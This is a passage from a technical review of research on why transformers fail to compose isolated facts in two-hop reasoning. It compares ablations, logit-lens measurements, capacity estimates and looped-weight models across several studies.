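Nothing in the training data directly rewards the model for using an isolated fact as a first hop, so Ye and colleagues see OI success as a by-product of how the states align. For composed facts, the r₁ state must both produce "Michelle" and serve as the bridge in two-hop examples, which ties the form that the upper layers use to the form that produces the output. The isolated fact (Malia, mother, Michelle) trains its r₁ state only to produce "Michelle", but this gradually draws the state into the same cluster, where the upper layers can use it.

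For the second hop, by contrast, the inputs (Michelle, home town) and (Barack, wife, home town) share no hidden state through which learning from one could transfer to the other.

If this account is right, OI success should depend on the composed facts also appearing on their own in training, because these standalone statements link the two forms. Ye and colleagues removed all of the standalone statements of composed facts, but kept the two-hop examples and the facts that appear only in isolation. OI accuracy stayed near chance, while the model still learned to answer II queries.

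With this mix of data, the model could at first name the bridge entity for composed facts that it had never seen on their own, but it lost this ability as II accuracy continued to rise. Its bridge states had apparently changed to ones that worked for the second hop but no longer decoded as the entity. The isolated facts still trained their r₁ states to produce the entity as an output, so those states no longer matched the ones that the upper layers used.

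This is a fairly clean example of a failure caused by the form of a hidden state. The model had learned who Malia's mother is, and its success on II queries shows that the upper layers could get from Michelle to 1964, but the hidden state that reached them wasn't in a form they could use. This proves that such a mismatch can block a lookup in this kind of network. It doesn't establish whether a mismatch also blocks the lookup in IO queries, where the upper layers may have no fact to find.

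Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries "illusory", on the grounds that the model reuses states shaped by other facts. That seems too strong, because the model correctly answers queries it has never seen, and the patching results indicate that it does so through the bridge entity. The success is fragile, though, since it depends on the make-up of the training data.

Their experiment on the balance of composed and isolated facts shows how fragile. They kept the total number of facts fixed and varied the split. The last two columns give the average number of facts of each kind that lead to an entity, assuming the standard 20 facts per entity:

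| Composed / isolated | II queries | OI queries | Composed facts leading to each entity | Isolated facts leading to each entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | succeed | succeed | 16 | 4 |
| 50% / 50% | succeed | fail | 10 | 10 |
| 30% / 70% | succeed | fail | 6 | 14 |

In the two runs that failed, the alignment score also stayed low. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that composed facts must be in the majority before they can bring the isolated ones into their cluster. That is plausible, but the runs also differed in how many two-hop examples they included. Each run used the same number of two-hop examples per composed fact, so the 30/70 run had over 60% fewer in total than the 80/20 run. The model may have needed more examples of each entity as a bridge, or more training, rather than a majority of composed facts.

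The OI failures in this table limit the scope of the storage explanation. The explanation covers which facts the upper layers can look up. It doesn't guarantee that the lower layers will supply the bridge entity in a usable form, and they didn't when half of the facts were isolated.

### Composition in synthetic biographies

All of these experiments use arbitrary symbols, whereas real training data is text. Karmim and colleagues studied a similar failure in English, with models from 124 million to 774 million parameters. They invented people and gave each one a biography with six attributes, such as birthday, university and employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They wrote the biographies in five paraphrased versions with the facts in different orders, which helps a model recall each fact separately. They kept half of the people out of all two-hop text.

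For the other half, the exposed people, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements. Some left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and others named the friend. Karmim and colleagues wrote these statements in English, as tagged triples, or both, and compared nine mixtures with a baseline that had biographies only. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out half. Some of the results for the smallest model were:

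| Two-hop text in pretraining | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Two-hop questions, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% | 97% |
| English, friend named | 8% | 1% | 89% |
| English, friend not named | 62% | 1% | 75% |
| Triples, friend not named | 79% | 1% | 40% |
| English and triples, both named and not named | 83% | 1% | 83% |

Two-hop statements helped a great deal when they left out the friend's name, which is the bridge entity, but not at all when they always included it. A statement that includes the name lets the model read it from the text, so the model isn't trained to work it out. No mixture helped with held-out people, and in the baseline setting, larger models did no better on them either.

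The last column shows that the model lost some facts about held-out people, because two-hop statements took up 70% of the training text in most mixtures and left less room for biographies. This loss doesn't explain the two-hop failure. When the model answered both single-fact questions correctly, it got none of the two-hop questions about held-out people right, compared with up to 60% for exposed people in the test group.

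Like Ye and colleagues, Karmim and colleagues found that whether the bridge entity can be decoded is a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. With triples that left out the friend, the logit lens never detected the friend's name, yet the model correctly answered 79% of the two-hop questions about exposed people. With English statements that named the friend, the name was easy to decode, but accuracy was 8%. The logit lens readings were nearly the same for exposed and held-out people.

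The success with exposed people may reflect recall rather than composition. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe excluding any of the corresponding two-hop statements from pretraining. If the model had read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, it could answer the question by recalling that sentence, without identifying the friend. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by testing II chains that never appear in training.

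The split is by individual, so a failure on held-out people could come from either hop. Ye and colleagues' ablation suggests a more precise test, in which the pretraining text would describe the birthdays and universities of people's friends but leave out where certain friends work. If the model must practice the second hop separately for each fact, it should fail on those friends' employers but still answer other two-hop questions about the same people.

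## Locating and adding facts in the upper layers

Ye and colleagues' ablation did not show what practising a fact as a second hop adds to the network. Zhang and colleagues traced where a trained model looks up a single fact, then trained the upper layers directly on the isolated facts to see whether this would let the model compose them.

### Where the model looks up a single fact

When the model recalls (Michelle, home town, Chicago) on its own, it produces the answer at the position of "home town". Information about Michelle has to reach that position through attention, and Zhang and colleagues' attention masking shows in which layers this happens. Single facts and two-hop queries gave opposite results:

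| Blocked connection | Blocked in the lower layers | Blocked in layers 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact: relation to subject | accuracy falls sharply | little effect |
| Two-hop query: r₂ to r₁ | almost no effect | accuracy falls nearly to zero |

The two-hop results confirm that the r₂ position receives the bridge entity in layers 6–8. The single-fact results show that the "home town" position has received all the necessary information from "Michelle" by the end of layer 5.

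It is less clear what information the relation's position has received from the subject. The lower layers may have already looked up Chicago, or they may have only copied "Michelle" to that position, leaving layers 6–8 to look up Chicago with their own weights. In the second case, the upper layers would contain the fact, and blocking their attention to the subject would still not hurt recall. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the masking that the upper layers don't learn to recall single facts, but the masking alone can't rule out the second case.

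Their other measurement comes much closer to ruling it out. They took the hidden state at the relation's position after some layer ℓ and tried to predict the state at the same position after the last layer, L, using nothing more than a matrix:

h_L ≈ W · h_ℓ

They fitted W on some examples and tested it on others, measuring the squared error and cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states. For single facts, the fit from layer 5 was almost perfect.

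The test on unseen examples shows that the lookup must be finished by layer 5. The objects in this graph are random, so a matrix fitted on other people's home towns contains no information about Michelle's. It can turn her layer-5 state into the output for Chicago only if that state already specifies Chicago. The remaining computation converts the result into an output in the same way for every fact.

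The model evidently finishes looking up isolated facts by layer 5 as well. An average over all single facts could hide a late lookup for the isolated ones, because 95% of single facts are composed facts, which the model has a reason to look up early since they also serve as first hops. But late in training, Ye and colleagues could read the object of an isolated fact from layer 5 in 99.8% of cases. The first hop of a query is the same computation as recalling the single fact, so this result should apply to single-fact recall too.

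For two-hop queries, the matrix did much worse at layer 5, and the fit improved gradually over the layers above. Zhang and colleagues infer that the second hop needs nonlinear processing. That may be true, but the test doesn't show it, because at layer 5 the r₂ position holds "home town" and, as far as earlier tracing could detect, nothing about Michelle. No linear or nonlinear function of that state alone could yield Chicago. The poor fit shows that an input is missing, which the masking results had already established.

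These measurements fill much of the gap in Wang and colleagues' argument, which left open whether the upper layers held a version of the fact about Michelle's home town that worked only when "Michelle" was an input token. If they do hold one, the model doesn't seem to need it to recall the fact. This makes the storage explanation more plausible and removes the main reason to think that the upper layers already have the fact in another form. It doesn't show that the upper layers' weights contain no trace of the fact, because a network can hold information that it doesn't need.

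### Training the upper layers on isolated facts

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, it should help to put them there. Zhang and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They started from the model after 3.5 million steps of standard training. By then, the hidden states for each bridge entity had become similar across contexts, so a state collected from one query could stand in for a state from another.
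2. They ran some further standard training, to keep the model from losing its success on II and OI queries.
3. They collected layer-5 states from the two-hop training examples, taking the r₁ state for each entity and the r₂ state for each relation.
4. For each isolated fact, they fed the matching pair of states into layer 6. For Michelle's home town, this would be a state for Michelle from a query such as (Barack, wife, brother) and a state for "home town" from a chain about somebody else.
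5. They trained layers 6–8 to answer "Chicago", and then repeated the procedure from step 2.

The model was never trained on a two-hop example that used an isolated fact, yet its accuracy on IO and OO queries, which standard training had left near chance, rose substantially. The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run.

This is the most direct evidence so far about where the problem lies. Before the extra training, the lower layers already produced states that encoded the right bridge entity, and the upper layers already used such states for composed facts. Training the upper layers to map those same states to the missing answers was enough to fix many of the failing queries. The network therefore had room for these facts, and the states contained enough information to look them up.

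However, the extra training inputs are almost the same as those an IO query produces. When the model processes (Barack, wife, home town), its layer-5 states at r₁ and r₂ represent Michelle and "home town", and the extra training teaches layers 6–8 to answer that pair with "Chicago". Zhang and colleagues are right that this reveals no two-hop answers, since it never links Barack to Chicago, but it does train the model on the second hop of the test for every isolated fact. The result shows where the deficit is, but not that the model can now use facts that were left out of the extra training.

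OO queries are a slightly harder test. In (Malia, mother, home town), the state for Michelle comes from an isolated fact, while the states used in the extra training all came from composed facts. Improvement on these queries means that the upper layers can also use Michelle's state when it comes from a fact that was never used in a chain. This fits the model's earlier success on OI queries, which depends on the same similarity between states.

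The standard training between rounds can't be the whole cause of the improvement, because 3.5 million steps of it had not improved performance on these queries. But it updates all eight layers, so the lower layers may have adapted to the altered upper ones. The experiment therefore doesn't quite establish that changing layers 6–8 is sufficient. Freezing layers 1–5 throughout would test that, even if accuracy on other queries fell somewhat.

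The speed of the improvement is only weak evidence that the upper layers already held the facts and just had to learn to recognize a new form of the input. Wang and colleagues' model fitted 313,600 training examples from scratch in about 14,000 steps, so 7,750 steps should be ample for storing 2,000 new facts. The improvement is consistent with both explanations, but the separate finding that layers 6–8 have no fact-specific work to do when the model recalls a single fact favors new storage.

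### Using embeddings instead of hidden states

Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants that supply facts to the upper layers in a different form. They did this mainly to understand why a model with shared weights succeeds, but the variants also help separate the effect of having a fact in those layers from the effect of the form of the state used to look it up.

In one variant, they alternated standard training with extra training of the upper four layers (5–8) on all 40,000 facts, both composed and isolated. For each fact, they fed the raw embeddings of the subject and relation directly into layer 5, bypassing the lower four layers, and trained the upper layers to produce the object. The upper layers thus learned that Michelle's home town is Chicago, but only when Michelle was represented by her raw embedding, which normally enters at the bottom of the network.

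In the other variant, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on all the single facts. They also removed the single facts from the standard training data, which left only two-hop examples for the network as a whole. The approximate accuracies were:

| Training | IO queries | OI queries | OO queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | near 0% | over 80% | near 0% |
| Standard, plus upper half on embeddings | nearly 100% | 6% | 4% |
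| Both halves separately on embeddings | high | 25% | 15% |

The near-perfect IO score in the first variant is in one respect more impressive than the repair described above, which trained the upper layers on "home town" with the same kind of state they would receive in the test. In the first variant, the upper layers learned Michelle's home town only from her embedding, but then had to find it from a hidden state computed by the lower layers.

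Zhang and colleagues explain this transfer by an alignment between the two forms. The two-hop examples probably cause this alignment. After the extra training, the upper layers can look up Michelle's birth year from her embedding. The model can then answer (Barack, wife, born in) most easily if its lower layers turn (Barack, wife) into something that works like that embedding. Once they do, the upper layers can also look up the other facts they store about Michelle, including her home town.

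Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the second hop needs a matching training query therefore holds for the standard training they studied, but not in general. The upper layers can learn the second-hop fact in isolation and then use it in a chain if the bridge entity reaches them in a compatible form.

In the OI case, accuracy falls from over 80% to 6%, even though the upper layers hold the second fact. For (Malia, mother, born in), they have Michelle's birth year from both the two-hop examples and the embeddings. The problem must therefore lie in what the lower layers pass to them.

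Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on the same facts in two forms causes interference. A more specific possibility is that the extra training removes the need to look up isolated facts early. Because the upper half now stores who Malia's mother is, the lower half can pass "Malia" and "mother" along and leave the lookup to layers 5–8. This would not work for two-hop examples, which need the bridge entity halfway through the layers, but an isolated fact can be looked up later. If this is what happens, the logit lens should often fail to find Michelle at the r₁ position after layer 4, even though the model still outputs her name correctly at the end.

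The second variant fits this account reasonably well. Training the lower half separately forces it to look up every fact on its own, and OI accuracy rises to 25%, still far below the standard model's score. The lower half learns to produce Michelle in output form, but the upper half needs her in input form, and for isolated facts no two-hop example aligns the two forms. This mismatch may cause some of the remaining errors.

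OO accuracy is low in both variants because both hops have to work. If the hops failed independently, a model with nearly perfect IO accuracy and 6% OI accuracy should answer about 6% of OO queries, close to the 4% observed. For the second variant, the same calculation gives a little under 25%, but the observed accuracy is 15%, so a bridge state from an isolated fact seems to work less well when the second fact is isolated too.

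Storing the isolated facts in the upper layers can thus repair the second hop, as the storage explanation predicts. But two-hop reasoning also requires the bridge entity to reach those layers in a form that fits the stored fact.

### A missing skill or a missing fact

Zhang and colleagues describe their findings in different terms. They argue that the upper layers learn from single facts "to map them to outputs rather than to reason over them", and that missing knowledge isn't the cause of the failure, since the model recalls both facts. When the model recalls Michelle's home town, layer 5 already represents Chicago, and the upper layers only convert this into an output. In a two-hop query, the upper layers instead receive Michelle and "home town", which they have never learned to reason from.

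This description of what single-fact training does to the upper layers agrees well with the linear fit, but it is ambiguous as an explanation of the failure. "Reasoning" could mean a general skill of applying a relation to an entity represented by a hidden state, or just the ability to get from Michelle and "home town" to Chicago.

The model clearly has the general skill, because the same upper layers answer II queries almost perfectly, including those that go through Michelle and those that end in "home town". But they can't combine the entity Michelle with the relation "home town".

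Because the facts are random, producing the answer requires a stored association between it and the two inputs, and that association is the fact. Saying that the upper layers have not learned to reason over Michelle's home town therefore means that they don't store it in a usable form. The claim that no knowledge is missing is true only of the network as a whole.

Zhang and Chen repeat the "mapping" account when they review earlier work, but they attribute their own standard model's failure to the missing second copy of each fact. The two accounts are compatible if "mapping" refers to what the upper layers do with single facts and the missing copy explains why this doesn't help with the second hop.

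One version of the skill account predicts instead that learning to compose some isolated facts might enable the model to compose the rest. In this version, the upper layers do contain the isolated facts, but the model treats them as a separate class to which it never learned to apply its two-hop procedure.

A small change to Zhang and colleagues' intervention would test this. They trained the upper layers on all 2,000 isolated facts, so every IO and OO query in their test used a rehearsed fact as its second hop. One could instead train the upper layers on a random 1,000 and test the other 1,000 separately. Both halves should stay in the single-fact data so that the model still recalls them equally well. If the upper layers lack a separate entry for each fact, accuracy should rise only for the half used to train those layers. If they lack a skill, or the ability to recognize a form of input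 common to all these facts, accuracy should rise for the other half too.

Standard training already provides some evidence on how this would turn out. The model practises nearly 38,000 composed facts as second hops, yet this does not help it compose the 2,000 isolated ones, so it would be surprising if practice with 1,000 more facts did. Ye and colleagues' ablation suggests the same. The facts they barred from the second-hop role still appeared in chains as first hops, so the model had no obvious reason to treat them as a separate class, but it still failed to use them as second hops.

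The split test would still be worthwhile, because it starts from a finished model and would show directly whether rehearsing one isolated fact helps another. Venuto and Venuto ran a similar test with a different method, restating single facts in the training data at the position of the second hop. When they did this for only some of the isolated facts, OO accuracy on their small graph rose only part of the way, as expected if each fact needs its own entry. But they report a single accuracy for all OO queries, so the partial rise could also reflect a modest improvement on every fact, restated or not. On the standard graph, accuracy did not rise at all, possibly because the training was too short.

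### Counting copies by capacity

A different way to test for separate entries is to ask how much storage they take up. Johnston and colleagues' capacity measurements, which favored the assumption that models store each fact twice, rest on three estimates of the information in a dataset. For N people with names drawn from N₀ possibilities, where attribute a has |Vₐ| possible values and |R| is the number of relations between people, they are:

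- each fact stored once: N·log₂N₀ + N·Σ log₂|Vₐ|
- each fact stored twice: N·log₂N₀ + 2N·Σ log₂|Vₐ|
- each two-hop answer stored separately: N·log₂N₀ + |R|·N·Σ log₂|Vₐ|

The sums run over all attributes. Johnston and colleagues use a trained model's remaining errors to calculate how much information it is missing, subtract that amount, and compare the result with the 2-bit limit.

A rough calculation shows how well this can separate the assumptions. Take 10,000 people with 17 relations to one another, and leave out the four other attributes in the study, such as birth city. Each relation picks out one person in 10,000, which takes 13.3 bits, and a name takes 38.5 bits:

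| Assumption | Bits per person | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 264 | 1.3 million |
| Each fact twice | 490 | 2.5 million |
| Each two-hop answer separately | 3,879 | 19 million |

Memorizing the answers separately would take so much more capacity that the method could easily detect it. Storing two copies instead of one takes less than twice the capacity, but the difference is still larger than the uncertainty about the limit itself (1.6 versus 2 bits per parameter).

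The lower figure is puzzling, though, because if Johnston and colleagues' two-hop models stored two copies, they came close to 2 bits per parameter, more than the same kind of model reached on simple questions. The models may have shared some storage between the copies, or the estimate may be too high. Johnston and colleagues call part of the calculation a very crude approximation. The measurements are stronger evidence against a single shared copy than for two complete ones.

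Their tests on held-out questions bear more directly on individual facts. They removed seven kinds of material from the two-hop training questions while keeping every fact in the one-hop questions. In one test, they removed every two-hop question whose second hop used certain pairs of a person and an attribute, such as Mary and her employer. The models then failed on questions that needed those pairs for the second hop. This test is much the same as Ye and colleagues' ablation and gives the same result in templated English, with multi-token names and a different transformer design.

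When Johnston and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate person first, the models always succeeded with facts held out from the second hop. Once the person's name is in the text, the model can look up the employer as it would for a one-hop question. This result shows that such facts are not inherently hard to use in a chain, but it would be expected under either explanation.

Johnston and colleagues report another result that is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. When they removed certain facts from the first-hop role, the models that answered directly failed on those questions as well. These models could answer a question missing from the training data only if both of its hops had appeared there in the right roles. Johnston and colleagues conclude that a model fills two separate stores, one for each hop, and that one-hop questions contribute to neither. Yet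 Ye and colleagues' models learned to answer OI queries, and Zhang and colleagues' standard model reached over 80% on them, so in those models learning a fact in isolation was evidently enough to make it usable as a first hop.

The size of the models may be part of the reason. Johnston and colleagues deliberately chose models that could barely store the training facts, and used ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Success on OI queries comes late even in a larger model with spare capacity, and it disappears when the balance of the training data changes.

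The format of the questions may matter more. In the symbolic task, training on a single fact shapes the r₁ state that the second hop uses. Johnston and colleagues' one-hop questions have the form "What was Bob's mother?", and the model answers only after the question mark. A two-hop question has another possessive after "mother" instead of the question mark. The model can therefore learn to answer the one-hop question without identifying Bob's mother at the position where a two-hop question needs that information.

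If this is the reason, success on OI queries depends partly on a helpful feature of the symbolic format that ordinary text would often lack. An easy test would be to add a question mark before the answer in the symbolic task. OI accuracy should then fall even with the same graph, network and facts, while IO accuracy should stay near zero.

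## Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers

Extra training can put isolated facts into the upper layers. Giving the upper layers the same weights as the lower ones also makes those facts available there. In an eight-layer network, layers 5–8 then become a second pass through layers 1–4, and researchers call the network looped. When it learns (Michelle, home town, Chicago) as an isolated fact, both passes can use the weights that store it.

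If isolated facts fail as second hops only because the upper layers lack a copy of them, looping should end the failure. A looped network keeps composed and isolated facts in the same layers, and both passes can use all of them, so the storage explanation also makes a stricter prediction that an isolated fact should work as a second hop about as well as a composed one, and about as early in training. Accuracy on IO queries should stay close to accuracy on II queries throughout training, and accuracy on OO queries should stay close to accuracy on OI queries.

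Extra capacity couldn't account for a success, because looping halves the number of weights in the layers.

### Looped models learn to use isolated facts

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by tying the first four layers to the last four and training on the standard graph, with 12.6 two-hop examples per composed fact. OO accuracy, which had stayed at zero in every run with separate weights, rose, but "much more slowly" than II accuracy. The storage explanation therefore correctly predicted that looping would help, but did not predict the delay.

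Kohli and colleagues used the standard training data to train models that ran each input through a stack of four layers once, twice, four times or eight times. The single-pass model, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, failed completely on OO queries. The two-pass model learned to answer them after about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data), and the four-pass model after about 2,000. The four-pass model also took fewer hours to learn them, although each of its training steps takes more computation.

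A second pass also makes the network deeper, which might explain the improvement. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers. Its OO accuracy stayed at zero however long they trained it, so extra depth alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The stages of learning came in the same order as in Wang and colleagues' run. The four-pass model first fitted its training data, then learned to answer II queries, and improved on OO queries only once its II accuracy was nearly perfect. (Kohli and colleagues put this last stage at around 10,000 epochs in one place and 2,000 in another, so the timing is rough, but training accuracy had peaked by about 100.)

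The advantage of four passes over two is weak evidence about storage, because the second pass already gives access to every fact. More processing can help for other reasons. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tests Ouro, a family of looped language models, on questions whose facts were in the prompt. The first pass was enough for nearly all one-hop questions, but it failed on 42% of the two-hop questions in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one, even though neither model needed to have stored the facts.

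Kohli and colleagues found another possible cause of the OO failure. In their eight-layer transformer, the bridge entity became decodable by layer 5 for II queries but only from layer 7 for OO queries. They suggest that the model retrieves an isolated first fact too late to use it for a second lookup. Looping could fix this too, by making the model retrieve the fact in the first pass.

This can't fully explain why standard transformers fail. IO queries fail even though they begin with a composed fact, which the model retrieves in time. Wang and colleagues also found the bridge entity at layer 5 in OO queries. But this does mean that success on OO queries alone doesn't show which problem looping has solved. IO queries are a better test because their first hop already works without looping.

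### Separate results for each hop

Zhang and colleagues tested all four types of query. They shared weights between the bottom and top four layers of their GPT-style model and trained it for 1.2 million steps, about a third as many as the standard model. They also tried an architecture based on Llama, a more recent family of language models, and trained both on facts from Wikidata. The looped models' accuracies were:

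| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbolic | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbolic | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The GPT-style model scored near zero on symbolic IO queries when its layers had separate weights. The looped version answered 97% of them correctly, although no training example used an isolated fact as the second hop.

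The Wikidata results extend this to real facts, but they are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues selected the 100 best-connected people in a large collection of Wikidata facts, along with their neighbors and the facts linking them. This gave them 15,375 composed and 809 isolated facts. Real facts are partly predictable, so they tried to limit guessing by capping each answer at a fifth of the chains for any pair of relations and dropping pairs with fewer than ten different answers. Some guessing is still possible, and they don't report a comparison model with separate weights trained on the same facts.

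The paper gives two sets of accuracies for the looped model on symbolic data. The main results report 97% on OI queries and 84% on OO queries, while an appendix reports 80% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their experiment on depth suggests a reason. They trained looped models with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, and the deeper ones generalized better. The four-layer model was unstable and reached only about 10% on OO queries. They write that adding layers breaks the "bottleneck" in their original looped run.

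The lower figures therefore probably come from the eight-layer model, and the higher ones from a deeper model, although the main text describes the latter as the same GPT-style model used earlier. If so, the lower figures are the right ones to compare with the standard eight-layer transformer, which scored over 80% on OI queries and near zero on OO queries. Looping then left OI accuracy about the same and raised OO accuracy to 60%. (The description of the depth experiment says both that every model nearly solved IO queries and that IO accuracy depended on depth. One of these is presumably a slip for OI.)

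Both sets of figures show that looping helps a great deal. But the looped models don't meet the stricter prediction, since IO accuracy is 3 to 25 points below II accuracy in every row of the table. If access to the second fact had been the only problem, looping should have closed this gap.

Two isolated facts evidently still cause more errors together than their separate effects would suggest. If the two hops failed independently, OO accuracy would be roughly the product of OI and IO accuracy, which is 94%, 82%, 77% and 73% for the four rows. The models' actual OO accuracy was 84%, 54%, 66% and 62%.

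An imperfect bridge state would produce this pattern. In two-hop training, the second pass learns to look up composed facts from whatever state the first pass produces, even if it poorly matches the entity's embedding. Isolated facts aren't trained this way, so looking them up depends more on a good match. If the first-hop fact is isolated too, the match is probably worse, because no two-hop example has trained that state either. Errors would then be most common in OO queries.

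### How looping changes the bridge state

Looping gives the second pass access to all the stored facts, and it also changes how the bridge entity is represented when it reaches that pass. If Michelle's hidden state resembles her embedding, the network can use the same stored fact for single-fact recall and for the second hop. Looping therefore creates a training pressure to make the two representations alike, which is absent when each half of the network has its own weights.

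Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity. They compared the state at the end of layer 4, where the first pass ends, with the embedding of the entity or relation it represents. They also compared the state after layer 5 in a two-hop query with the state after layer 1 when the same entity or relation is an input token:

| Comparison | Bridge entity, standard | Bridge entity, looped | Second relation, standard | Second relation, looped |
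|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 with embedding | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Layer 5 with layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the looped model, Michelle's state after the first pass is much closer to her embedding, and one layer later it is closer still to the state her token would produce. The relation's state, by contrast, is less like its embedding after layer 4 than in the standard model, but it matches closely after layer 5. The first layer of the second pass, which shares layer 1's weights, seems to do part of the conversion.

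The comparison between layers 5 and 1 somewhat exaggerates the contrast. With separate weights, there is no reason for those layers to represent Michelle the same way, so a similarity of zero doesn't mean the upper layers can't use her state. With shared weights, the two layers might add similar components to every state, which would raise the similarity even between two different entities. Comparing Michelle's state with someone else's would show how much of the 0.81 similarity is specific to her. The comparison with the embedding is less open to this objection and also shows a clear increase for the bridge entity.

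Zhang and colleagues found the same alignment in IO queries, so it isn't limited to combinations that the model practiced. They think it explains why the looped model succeeds. That is compatible with the storage explanation, because a model can use a stored fact only if it can look it up. But looping should also help if the upper layers had always contained Michelle's home town and needed a different form of "Michelle" to find it, so the looped model's success doesn't show that storage is the cause.

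Kohli and colleagues' models may also have benefited from how they were initialized. To keep training stable, each layer was set to leave its input unchanged at first, so at the start of training the second pass received the token embeddings themselves. The hidden states may have stayed closer to the embeddings as a result. Kohli and colleagues didn't compare this with ordinary initialization in their two-hop experiments, so it's hard to say how much it mattered.

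### The delay before isolated facts work

If access were the only problem, a looped model should be able to answer an OO query once it can retrieve the bridge entity and has learned to do second hops. He and colleagues found a long delay instead. They trained a model with shared weights on the standard graph, with 18 two-hop examples per composed fact, and used the logit lens to follow its progress on OO queries:

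| Stage | Training steps |
|---|---|
| The model fits its training data | by about 100,000 |
| The bridge entity becomes consistently decodable | over the next 200,000 |
| The final answers become reliably correct | after about 1 million |

For hundreds of thousands of steps, the model could retrieve Michelle when given (Malia, mother, home town) and had learned that Michelle's home town is Chicago, but it often failed to produce "Chicago". The second pass probably couldn't yet use Michelle's state to find this particular fact. A missing copy of the fact is an unlikely reason, because both passes used the same weights.

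The logit lens doesn't show whether the bridge entity's state was in an unusable form or was usable but appeared too late for the remaining layers to complete the second lookup. An entity can be decodable before its state is usable, as the delayed OI success in Ye and colleagues' standard model showed. He and colleagues report that the bridge entity appeared in intermediate layers, which makes late appearance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

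They also shortened the delay by adding training examples that used the test queries' isolated facts in the same positions as the test, always paired with a composed fact. They kept the test combinations, in which both facts are isolated, out of the training data. Within 300,000 steps, whenever this model answered an OO query correctly, the logit lens showed the right bridge entity in its intermediate layers.

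In a standard transformer, such practice could help by putting a copy of the fact in the upper layers. A looped model already has the fact in the weights that its second pass uses, so practice must help in some other way, perhaps by training the second pass to find Chicago from the imperfect representation of Michelle it receives from the first pass.

When He and colleagues added only the examples with isolated facts as second hops, OO accuracy also rose late in training, but they couldn't decode the bridge entity with the logit lens. They call this "fake" grokking. The model could still be using the entity in a form the logit lens can't decode. But when they later taught this model new facts, it memorized them without learning to combine them with old ones, which better supports their view that it was solving the task differently.

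That test of new facts is the most direct evidence that looping doesn't immediately make every stored fact usable as a second hop. He and colleagues gave existing entities 2,000 new facts, with relations those entities hadn't had before. They continued training on these facts, along with 8,000 of the old composed facts and every two-hop query those 8,000 could form. The new facts never appeared in a two-hop example.

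A model that had grokked on the original data could use a new fact as a first hop almost as soon as it learned the fact. For example, if the model learns that Craig's teacher is Michelle, it can say when Craig's teacher was born. When the new fact was the second hop, the model recovered the correct bridge entity but failed to give the answer. To get the answer right, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts.

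A looped model can therefore fail on IO queries in much the same way as a standard transformer. It has learned the new fact, it can retrieve the bridge entity, and its second pass has access to the weights that store the fact. The entity had also served as a bridge before. But the model still lacks a way to get from the bridge state to the new fact.

One possible explanation is that shared weights can still contain two versions of a fact, one triggered by Michelle's embedding and the other by the hidden state that represents her in a two-hop query. Composed facts would have both versions because training uses them in both ways, while isolated facts would have only the first. The second pass would therefore fail to recall Michelle's home town, even though the same layers recall it when the fact is queried alone.

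This would also explain why the problem eventually goes away. By Wang and colleagues' count, storing two versions of the facts takes up to 78,000 items, while storing one version of each takes 40,000. Weight decay should slowly move the model toward the smaller arrangement, in which Michelle's hidden state resembles her embedding and both hops use the same version of each fact. Isolated facts would then become usable without any practice. This remains a conjecture, but one could test it by checking whether the weights shrink as OO accuracy rises.

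### Replacing the bridge state without retraining

A cleaner test changes only the form of the bridge state. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a looped model. They used two separate graphs, each with 500 entities, 5,000 facts and the same 50 relations. The model learned all 10,000 facts individually, but its 10,000 two-hop examples came only from the first graph. They then tested it on new two-hop queries from both graphs.

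In this entity split, the second graph's entities were never bridges in training, so the test on that graph is harder than the usual OO test. After 3,000 epochs, the looped model answered 71.1% of the new queries from the first graph but only 8.3% of those from the second.

Fu and colleagues then tested the model after a single pass. It already recalled every individual fact correctly, which confirms that the shared layers could complete one lookup in one pass. It answered only 8.8% of its two-hop training examples correctly at that point, compared with 100% after both passes, so most of the composition happened in the second pass. The first pass also identified the bridge entity with a probability of about 1 on both graphs.

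The model thus had everything that the storage explanation requires. But the cosine similarity between the bridge state and the entity's embedding was only 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second. To find out whether this mattered, Fu and colleagues intervened between the two passes:

1. They ran the first pass as usual and took the hidden state h at the r₁ position.
2. They found the entity that this state most strongly predicted, b̂.
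3. They replaced h with a mixture of itself and the normalized embedding of b̂: h ← (1 − α)·h + α·Norm(e(b̂)), where e(b̂) is the embedding and α sets the strength of the change.
4. They ran the second pass with everything else unchanged.

With α at zero, the model works as before. Raising α to 0.1 increased accuracy on the second graph from 8.3% to 25.9%, and at around 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both graphs.

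The intervention adds no information about the answer, because it changes no weights and uses the model's own prediction of the bridge entity rather than the correct one. The second pass must therefore already have been able to retrieve nearly all of the missing facts if it received the entity in a suitable form. In this model, the form of the bridge state accounts for almost the whole failure.

The difference in similarity between the two graphs is small, given how much their accuracies differ. It probably matters more that two-hop training had taught the second pass to handle the imperfect states of entities in the first graph. For the second graph, the pass had only learned to look up facts from embeddings, so it depended on the state being close to an embedding.

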